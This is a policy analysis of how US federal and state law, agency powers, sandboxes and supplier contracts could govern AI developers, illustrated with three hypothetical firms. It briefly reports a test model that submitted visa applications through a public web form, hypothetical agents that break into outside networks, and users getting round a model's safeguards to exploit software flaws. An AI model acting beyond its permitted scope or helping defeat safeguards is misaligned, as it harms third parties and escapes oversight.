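Since the election, Cruz has talked about next year instead. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes him as hoping that the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. The senators have not agreed on a bill, so there is no definition to check the three firms against.

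The FRONTIER Act has not made much progress either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

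Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when they take control in January, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), so a bill will probably need a good number of Republicans. Associated Press also reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which core ideas to include or on whether to override state law. Duties for developers below the frontier will be hard to add to the FRONTIER Act because its Republican supporters like its narrowness. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen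 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praises the bill for sparing "startups and innovators".

### How federal law could block state statutes

States may move faster than Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. But Congress can override state law, and the FRONTIER Act would do so in a way that would significantly affect small firms.

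Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the section's targets. The sponsors plainly intend it to cover laws already in force, though the word "new" could suggest that those laws survive.

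This ban covers far more firms than the bill's duties do. It protects any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size, unless the entity only deploys the model. That includes Firms A and B but probably not Firm C, which writes software around another company's model.

For disclosure and audits, a state could argue that the ban leaves it free to regulate Firm A, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. The incident-reporting ban has no such limit. It applies to reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", so a state could not use a statute aimed at AI developers to require Firm B to report that its agent had broken into a stranger's network. Federal law would not require that report either, although incident reporting is among the least burdensome and most useful duties for Firm B.

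States could still require Firm B to test its agent, secure its weights and vet its customers, and could bar it from retaliating against whistleblowers. They could also keep general laws, child-protection rules, rules on how businesses use AI, and conditions on their own purchasing. But a state that could not require an outside audit would have difficulty checking the tests.

The June draft would have displaced every state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected it to reach California's training-data law, AB 2013, and parts of its law on marking AI-generated content. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state legislators signed a letter against the draft, fearing that technology companies would use the provision in court against a much wider range of state measures.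 The sponsors' revisions won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the draft, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. The July bill covers fewer subjects than the draft but has no expiry date.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would change the ban to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws that protect people more than the federal statute would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted. A state rule for Firm B should survive, since it would add protection where federal law has none. Trahan has not published the full text, which will have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective.

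### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump has also tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. The order also threatened states that have such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports objections from members of both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who argued that "an executive order can't block states".

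DeSantis was right about the law. Federal statutes and regulations that an agency has authority to issue displace state law, but a president's instruction to agencies does not. The order therefore depends on lawsuits, grant conditions and pressure. The Justice Department formed the task force in January 2026, but several other steps had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly displaces laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to displace state law.

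xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, but Colorado replaced it with a narrower version before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Federal pressure can stop a state bill without a lawsuit. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's first bill, HB 286. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate even though it covered only developers above 10^26 operations.

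### Constitutional limits on state statutes

Even without a federal statute, courts can strike down a state law that interferes too much with trade between states. They infer this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over interstate commerce. A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. If a law treats both alike, a challenger can still try to show that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

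The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The farmers argued that the law was invalid because in practice it controlled farming outside the state and because its burdens outweighed its benefits. They did not claim that California favoured its own producers. All nine justices rejected the first argument as a general rule. The second failed five to four, and the five justices in the majority did not all agree on the reason.

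After *Ross*, a state can probably require Firm B to test all the agents it sells there, even if Firm B builds them in Texas and has to change them for all its customers. The split on the second argument leaves some risk. To reduce that risk, a legislature should treat local and outside firms alike, apply the law to products offered in the state, and record evidence of the local harm it wants to prevent. A rule covering models that a firm trains elsewhere and never offers in the state would be much easier to challenge.

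The First Amendment limits what Congress and the states can make companies say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are stricter about other required disclosures. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that California probably could not require pregnancy clinics that opposed abortion to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion.

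Two preliminary rulings in 2024 by the federal appeals court that covers California are closer to AI safety law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* the court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it ruled against a requirement that online businesses write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful content. The state did not ask businesses to publish those assessments, so filing a safety plan privately may not avoid the problem.

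Requirements to report registration details, release dates and incidents look fairly safe from challenge, because these are facts about a product or an event. A requirement that Firm B's safety plan include its opinion of how dangerous its agent is would be easier to challenge. The state could reply that, unlike in the social media cases, a hacking agent's dangers have little to do with anybody's opinions. A drafter can lower the risk by asking for test results instead of opinions, and by requiring conduct, such as running the test or encrypting the weights, wherever that is enough.

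### One national rule or a federal floor

Supporters of a single national rule often argue on behalf of small firms. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a December panel that inconsistent state requirements cost smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. The association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes.

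Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI cross state lines.

Opponents answer that Congress is slow and a ban on state rules may leave nothing in their place. Fiefia told the same panel that states can test approaches for Congress to build on, and said of the June draft's freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and courts to resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal duties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, as saying that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

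The small-business argument is a weak reason to displace the laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace. The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws place no duties on Firms A, B and C, so removing them would save these firms nothing today. The rules that burden small firms cover chatbots, lending, hiring and similar uses, and the bill would mostly leave them in place.

The argument will be stronger if states begin to regulate below the frontier. A one-page registration takes Firm B about a day, so registering in five states would take about a week. Audits are a bigger worry. If five states each required a separate audit at about $35,000 a year, Firm B would pay $175,000 a year, more than 1% of its revenue, for five audits of the same agent.

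Congress can address this without barring states from acting. It could preempt state duties only where the federal statute imposes its own duty on the same firm and subject, and require every state to accept a common incident form and a single audit. Firm B would face at most one set of paperwork. If Congress left Firm B out of the statute, a state that had seen a hacking agent go wrong could still regulate the firm.

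## Using powers agencies already have

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and another in May. President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by announcing that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and fix them. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the task force considers reporting a national security duty, but mentions no way to check compliance and no penalty. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting the following week, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

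An announcement like this is only a firm request unless a statute supports it. An agency that wants to bind a small AI company without new legislation has to find the power in an existing law.

### Testing an agency's authority

A lawyer checking an agency's power reads its statute to see whom it covers, what harm it is meant to prevent, and what the agency may do about that harm.

A statute's definitions usually determine whether it covers a developer. Some statutes cover nearly every business, and others only the makers of a particular kind of product. It is easier to misjudge whether a statute covers the harm. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have staff vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The workplace safety agency plainly had power over employers, but the court held that its statute concerned workplace dangers, and that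 Covid-19 was a danger people faced everywhere.

An agency may issue a rule, issue an order or bring an enforcement case. A rule binds every firm of a given kind. The agency usually publishes a draft and answers comments first, which often takes more than a year. An order requires a named firm to do something, such as hand over records or recall a product. In an enforcement case, the agency accuses a firm of having already broken the law. The result binds only that firm, though other firms will take note of it. Many statutes allow one of these actions and make the others difficult. An agency may therefore have power over Firm B, and over the harm Firm B might do, but be able to act only after the harm occurs.

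Some agencies also have power over an AI firm because it supplies a business they regulate, and the government can set terms when it buys from the firm. The powers below bind the firm directly.

### Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

For 40 years, *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) required judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a fisheries rule that made herring boats pay up to about $710 a day for observers the government required them to carry. The statute did not clearly say who should pay.

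An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. Congress can also leave a decision to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and the court then checks only that the agency has stayed within the authority Congress gave it.

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must show "clear congressional authorization". The case concerned whether the Environmental Protection Agency could use an old and little-used provision to push power companies from coal towards gas and renewables. The court also reads statutes closely when the president invokes national security. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) it held that a 1977 emergency-powers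 statute did not allow the president to impose tariffs.

An agency that claimed a 1950s statute let it license every AI model in the country would probably lose on both grounds. A rule for a few dozen sellers of hacking agents has a better chance because its economic effect is small. But a challenger would argue that the court should also consider the agency's legal theory, since a reading of the statute broad enough to cover those sellers would cover everyone else too. It would be safer for the agency to choose a reading that has a natural limit.

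Neither doctrine prevents old statutory language from covering new technology. For example, Congress wrote the basic definition of a medical device in 1938, and it fits some software well.

### The Federal Trade Commission and state consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It covers nearly all businesses, including Firms A, B and C, but not banks, most non-profits and some transport and telecoms companies.

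A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. If Firm B advertises that its agent never leaves the permitted network, and the agent does, the FTC can bring a case. It could also bring one against a firm that published a safety plan and did not follow it. A firm that promises nothing faces much less risk of such a case, so this power, used alone, gives firms a reason to say nothing about safety. It works better alongside a state law that requires firms to publish a safety plan.

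The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 on state laws like Colorado's also applies the deception test to what AI systems produce. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the statement treats secretly steering a model's answers as deceptive, but not errors caused by the technology's limits. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this a fairly aggressive theory of regulating AI models. The statement would not be binding even if the FTC adopted it.

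The ban on unfair practices is closer to a safety duty, because a firm can violate it without having made any claim. To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC used this test against the hotel group Wyndham after thieves broke into its computers three times and took the details of more than 619,000 payment cards. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the FTC could treat such poor security as unfair. The FTC could similarly argue that Firm B acts unfairly if it leaves its altered weights unprotected or sells an agent without checking that it stays within limits.

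The FTC's order must then be specific. At LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, an employee installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a reasonable security programme, but in 2018 an appeals court threw the order out because it did not prohibit any specific act. An order against Firm B would have to list steps such as encrypting the weights and running each new version in a closed network first.

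The FTC has also narrowed its approach to products that other people misuse. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool, from offering a feature that could generate customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the ban. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier is responsible for a customer's deception in at least three situations: the supplier wrote the deceptive material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knew or had reason to know that the customer would use it to break the law. The order warns that the theory behind the ban would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers. Nobody had shown that any false review from Rytr was published.

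A hacking agent has an obvious legitimate use, so under this reasoning Firm B would be liable for supplying a criminal customer only if it knew or should have known what the customer intended. This standard is a poor basis for a duty to vet customers, because a firm that asks no questions learns less about what its customers intend. A later commission might revive the broader theory, but after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to defer to its reading of the statute.

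Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do while still pursuing companies that make false claims about them. The incidents of 2026 may be changing that. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that on 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It also plans to subpoena third-party AI organisations. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, so at least one member of the task force has the legal power to demand answers.

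Section 6(b) of the same Act suits incident reporting better than a subpoena does. It lets the FTC order companies to file written reports without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 the FTC used it to question seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency could send similar orders to Firm B and its competitors, asking how often their agents had strayed. To question ten or more firms, it would usually first need clearance from the White House budget office under a law meant to limit federal paperwork.

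The FTC is less useful for imposing lasting duties. Its procedure for writing rules about unfair practices is slow and requires the agency to show that the practice is widespread. It usually cannot fine a firm for a first violation of section 5. It first obtains an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order.

Many state consumer laws have similar wording and allow fines for a first violation. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which the state's investigation found was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell hospitals about known harmful uses. Pieces is very similar to Firm C. States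 also use these laws against the biggest developers. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Curi reports that they accuse it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much stronger powers over a smaller group of firms. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers anyone who makes a device, meaning a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Act expressly empowers the FDA to review many devices before sale, so an AI firm would gain little from invoking *Loper Bright*.

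IDx, an Iowa start-up, went through this process with software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor's interpretation. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

If the FDA regulated Firm C's agent as a device, Firm C could owe several of the duties that a safety statute would aim to impose. It would need evidence that the agent worked safely before selling it, and would have to report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days of learning of them. It would have to clear significant changes with the FDA or get a plan for expected changes approved in advance. Firm C would qualify for the reduced review fee available to companies with no more than $100 million in sales.

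Whether Firm C's agent is a medical device depends on what the firm sells it to do. An agent that reads a patient's blood sugar and changes the insulin dose almost certainly is a device, while one that only books appointments is not. In 2016 Congress excluded from the definition of a device some software that only advises a clinician, as long as the clinician can independently review the reasons for the advice and the software does not analyse medical images. Firm C could therefore leave the FDA's jurisdiction by adding real human review, which would be fairly good for patients.

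The FDA's power over an AI agent is limited to its medical purpose and does not extend to a bank's use of the same agent. The company that trained the underlying model is not a device maker merely because Firm C built a medical product on it.

### Vehicle equipment

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act applies to companies that make vehicles or vehicle equipment, including parts and accessories sold to improve a car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand information, set performance standards and order recalls of products with safety defects. It does not approve products before sale.

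In October 2016 NHTSA wrote to Comma.ai, a start-up that was about to sell a $999 kit for automating steering and braking in ordinary cars. The agency asked how the product worked and how it had been tested, and threatened fines of up to $21,000 a day if the company did not reply. Comma.ai's founder, George Hotz, cancelled the product the next day. About a month later, the company published the driving software for anyone to download and install.

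NHTSA stopped a small firm from selling an untested product by sending it a few pages of questions, without having to prove a defect. But the agency then had to deal with software that people could install themselves, much as a regulator would if Firm B published its agent's weights.

NHTSA also has the best working example of incident reporting for AI products. An order it first issued in 2021 requires named makers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems to report certain crashes. In 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

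The statute is limited to road safety, so it would not currently apply to Firms A, B or C. It would apply if one of them sold a model for driving lorries. NHTSA would still have trouble writing a standard for such a model, because the Act requires standards to be stated in objective terms, and a neural network's judgment at a junction is harder to measure on a test track than a stopping distance.

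### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. Section 705 lets the president require reports and records from any person as needed to administer the Act, including to study the industries that supply national defence. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 relied on this section of the Defense Production Act. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including safety test results and how they protected the weights. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that companies would begin doing so. Commerce proposed permanent quarterly reports that September. President Trump revoked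 the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule.

The executive order, rather than the Act, set the compute threshold, so another president could lower it to cover Firm A, or replace it with a description of products like Firm B's, without a vote in Congress. The new order would be most open to legal challenge over its purpose. A survey of how many companies can build hacking agents, and how well they guard them, looks like a study of the defence industry, but a permanent safety-reporting system for AI companies looks more like ordinary regulation. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide, without deferring to the president, whether the order was a study or regulation. No court decided the question while the Biden order was in force.

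The section also only lets Commerce collect information. Commerce could demand Firm B's test results, but it could not use the section to make Firm B run the tests or keep an unsafe version off the market. Another part of the Act lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders, which does not help with safety.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic loosen its limits on military uses of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to the "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under presidents of both parties. Congress also has to keep renewing most of the Act. The stopgap law that Trump signed on 3 September, which funds the government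 only until 11 December 2026, extended a group of expiring programmes, including defence production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026).

### Export controls

Export controls are the only existing power that the US government has used to take a leading AI model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The government was worried that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit software flaws.

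Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July.

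Commerce cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, Mondaq, 2026) explains why Commerce's use of both powers was new. Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also stated in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think Commerce lacks it.

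The letter looks vulnerable under the ordinary *Loper Bright* approach. Judges give less weight to a reading that an agency has recently reversed, and a worldwide ban goes far beyond a regulation aimed at a few countries' intelligence services. However, Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has sued, claiming among other things that Commerce exceeded its powers. The case may end before the court rules on that claim, because Commerce has withdrawn the controls.

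Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes the company's view that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The draft bill that Anthropic has since circulated would allow only a federal judge in Washington to suspend a frontier model, at Commerce's request, and would bar every other agency from doing so. If Congress passed it, agencies could no longer use export controls to suspend the largest models.

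For Firm B, the older, narrower controls matter more. Since 2022 Commerce has required licences for some foreign sales of products designed to create or deliver intrusion software, meaning software that defeats a computer's defences to take data or run an intruder's commands. If this rule covers Firm B's agent, Firm B must already check who its foreign customers are. Commerce could use licence conditions to require stricter checks, or better protection for weights that foreign staff can see. Mondaq warns that sellers of security tools could also receive letters like Anthropic's if Commerce applies the same reasoning to them.

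These controls do not cover sales between Americans or, generally, software that its maker has published for anyone to download. Firm B could therefore avoid them by giving its agent away, which would be worse for safety.

Firm C could be harmed by an agency's letter to another company. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, companies that had built it into their products faced interruptions, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An agency that orders an upstream developer to stop at once should consider which hospitals depend on the model.

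| Power | Main tools | Duties it could support | Firms A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5, and state consumer laws | Cases and orders against one firm; written questions | Keeping safety promises, basic security | All three, mostly after a false claim or an injury |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Review before sale, rules, recalls | Testing, incident reports, checks on changes | C, if its agent diagnoses or treats without proper human review |
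| Vehicle Safety Act | Questions, recalls, standards | Incident reports, fixing defects | None |
| Defense Production Act | Compulsory reports | Reports on models, tests and security | A and B, if the link to defence holds |
| Export controls | Licences, letters to named firms | Vetting foreign customers, weight security | A and B, if they have foreign customers or staff; C through its supplier |

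### Utah's bargain with small firms

In a regulatory sandbox, the state relaxes a rule for one firm, for a limited time and on conditions. Because the firm volunteers, the agency can get it to accept duties that the agency has no power to impose.

Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may agree with a company to set aside a state rule for a trial, but only if the agency responsible for that rule also agrees. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial and a plan for controlling the risks. The office must audit the trial and can end it at any time for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice by 12 months each time.

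On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. State law normally requires a licensed prescriber. Nolla's app examines photographs of the patient's face and their medical history, then chooses from eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

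Moving to the lighter stages depends on results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the general terms for such pilots. The AI must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and must never miss a "hard stop", such as a patient who is pregnant or under 18. The company must report a critical failure within 24 hours and return to full human review. It must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own funds, and patients keep their right to sue.

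Utah learned some of this from an earlier pilot. Doctronic, another start-up, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state kept the pilot going but removed two drugs. It also changed the threshold for lighter review from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medicines. Nolla met the board before its own pilot started, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

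The American Medical Association still objects. Its chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that AI tools acting alone can meet the standards that apply to doctors. The same statute also requires the office both to encourage AI deployment and to audit it, which creates some tension. Publishing the agreements helps, because the licensing board and outside doctors can see what each company promised.

Other governments have similar schemes. Texas's AI law created a sandbox that can last 36 months. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes and gives small firms priority. A firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith in an EU sandbox does not face administrative fines, but it still has to pay for any damage it causes.

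A state can waive only its own rules, so Utah's agreement leaves the FDA free to act on Nolla's app. The app diagnoses a skin condition from photographs, a function that the FDA may regulate as a medical device.

The state must also have a rule that firms want waived. Firm C might accept strict conditions if licensing law otherwise kept its hospital agent from acting without a clinician. Firm B has no reason to apply for a waiver, because it can already sell its agent to any client who agrees to be attacked.

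## Requirements passed down from regulated customers

The statutes in the last section let an agency act against an AI firm directly, but each leaves gaps. An agency with no power over Firm C may still have considerable power over the hospitals and banks that buy Firm C's agent, and it can tell them what to demand from their suppliers. A duty that reaches an AI firm this way is called a flow-down. US regulators of banks, hospitals and the electricity grid have used flow-downs on software suppliers for years, so there is a record of how well they work.

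### From the regulator to the model provider

Suppose a banking agency, whose statute gives it power over banks, wants to hear quickly when software that moves customers' money malfunctions. It issues a rule that a bank may let an outside supplier's software make payments only if the supplier agrees by contract to report malfunctions within 24 hours.

A bank that wants Firm C's agent then puts that promise into the contract. Firm C can't keep the promise alone, because some faults begin in the model it rents, so it asks the model provider to report them within 12 hours. The provider may ask the same of its cloud company.

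Now suppose the provider hides a fault and the agent sends money to the wrong accounts. Firm C can claim damages from the provider, and the bank from Firm C. The agency can act only against the bank, and usually only if the bank left the term out or ignored signs of trouble. Software contracts tend to cap damages, often at about a year's fees. If the bank pays Firm C $200,000 a year, it may recover no more than that for a failure that costs it millions. The account-holders signed neither contract, so they usually cannot sue for breach of either.

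The method still has advantages. It needs no AI statute or compute threshold, and the customer that enforces the terms knows what the agent will be doing. Depending on their statutes, some agencies can act only against the customer, others can also inspect the supplier, and a few can penalise the supplier.

### Power over the customer only

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approve and enforce reliability standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, which are written by an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). By 2014, attackers had found a way around these companies' defences by planting malicious code in the installers that makers of industrial control software gave their customers. In *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016), or Order 829, FERC told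 NERC to write a standard for how these companies buy from suppliers.

Most commenters opposed the plan. Utilities' trade associations argued that FERC had no authority over suppliers and was about to assert it indirectly. FERC replied that the standard would place duties only on utilities and should not make them reopen existing contracts.

FERC (2018) approved the result, and the main standard, CIP-013, took effect in October 2020. A utility must have a plan for buying software and equipment for its more important control systems. Its purchasing process must address matters such as notice of security incidents from suppliers, disclosure of known weaknesses and control of remote access. But a note to the standard excludes the contract terms, and whether the supplier keeps to them, from the requirement. So an auditor can fault a utility for never considering incident notices, but not for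 asking for them and being refused.

FERC staff found in audits that some utilities assessed their suppliers inconsistently or ineffectively, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Initiates Rulemaking to Tighten Supply Chain Controls for Electric Infrastructure* (2024). Many plans also had no procedure for responding to the risks a utility identified. FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) gave NERC 18 months, until March 2027, to propose standards that close these gaps. The new standards will still bind only grid companies, because section 215 has not changed.

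In March 1998 Congress gave the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which regulates credit unions, temporary power to examine their technology suppliers, because of fears that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. After that power expired on 31 December 2001, the regulator needed suppliers' consent to review them. NCUA (2002) told credit unions that it planned ten more reviews that year and would give notice of any supplier that declined.

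The voluntary reviews lasted until 2013. According to NCUA's *Third-Party Vendor Authority* (2022), several suppliers turned down a review, and several others refused to make changes the agency recommended to protect their networks and members' data. In 2016 the banking agencies stopped including NCUA in their joint examinations of large suppliers, because it had no statutory power to conduct them. The paper is not neutral evidence, since NCUA wrote it to win its power back, and it gives no count of the refusals. Still, a voluntary scheme will predictably miss the suppliers with the most to hide. The federal government's access to AI models before release is also voluntary and has the same weakness.

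In May 2025 GAO, Congress's audit agency, again advised lawmakers to consider restoring NCUA's power to examine credit unions' suppliers, this time citing AI suppliers. NCUA's chairman was by then less supportive, and warned that examinations might reduce the quality and quantity of services credit unions can buy.

### Power to examine the supplier

Banking regulators have had more power since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank hires another company for certain services, the U.S. Code's *Regulation and examination of bank service companies* lets the bank's regulator regulate and examine the work "as if such services were being performed by the depository institution itself". The bank must also tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

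The agencies jointly examine the biggest technology suppliers and share the reports with client banks. Since 2022, their rules have also required a bank's supplier to tell the bank as soon as possible about a computer incident that materially disrupts its services for four hours or more, even if the contract does not mention such notice. The bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious incident.

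Firm C's payment agent probably falls under the Act, because it matches invoices and posts payments, and the Act applies to clerical, bookkeeping, accounting "or similar functions". An agent that writes a bank's advertisements probably does not. It is less clear whether the Act covers the model provider. The Act covers services that a bank has another company perform "by contract or otherwise", so an examiner could argue that the provider does part of Firm C's job. The provider would reply that it sells a general tool to everyone, as a power company does. After *Loper Bright*, a court would settle the question without deferring to the agency.

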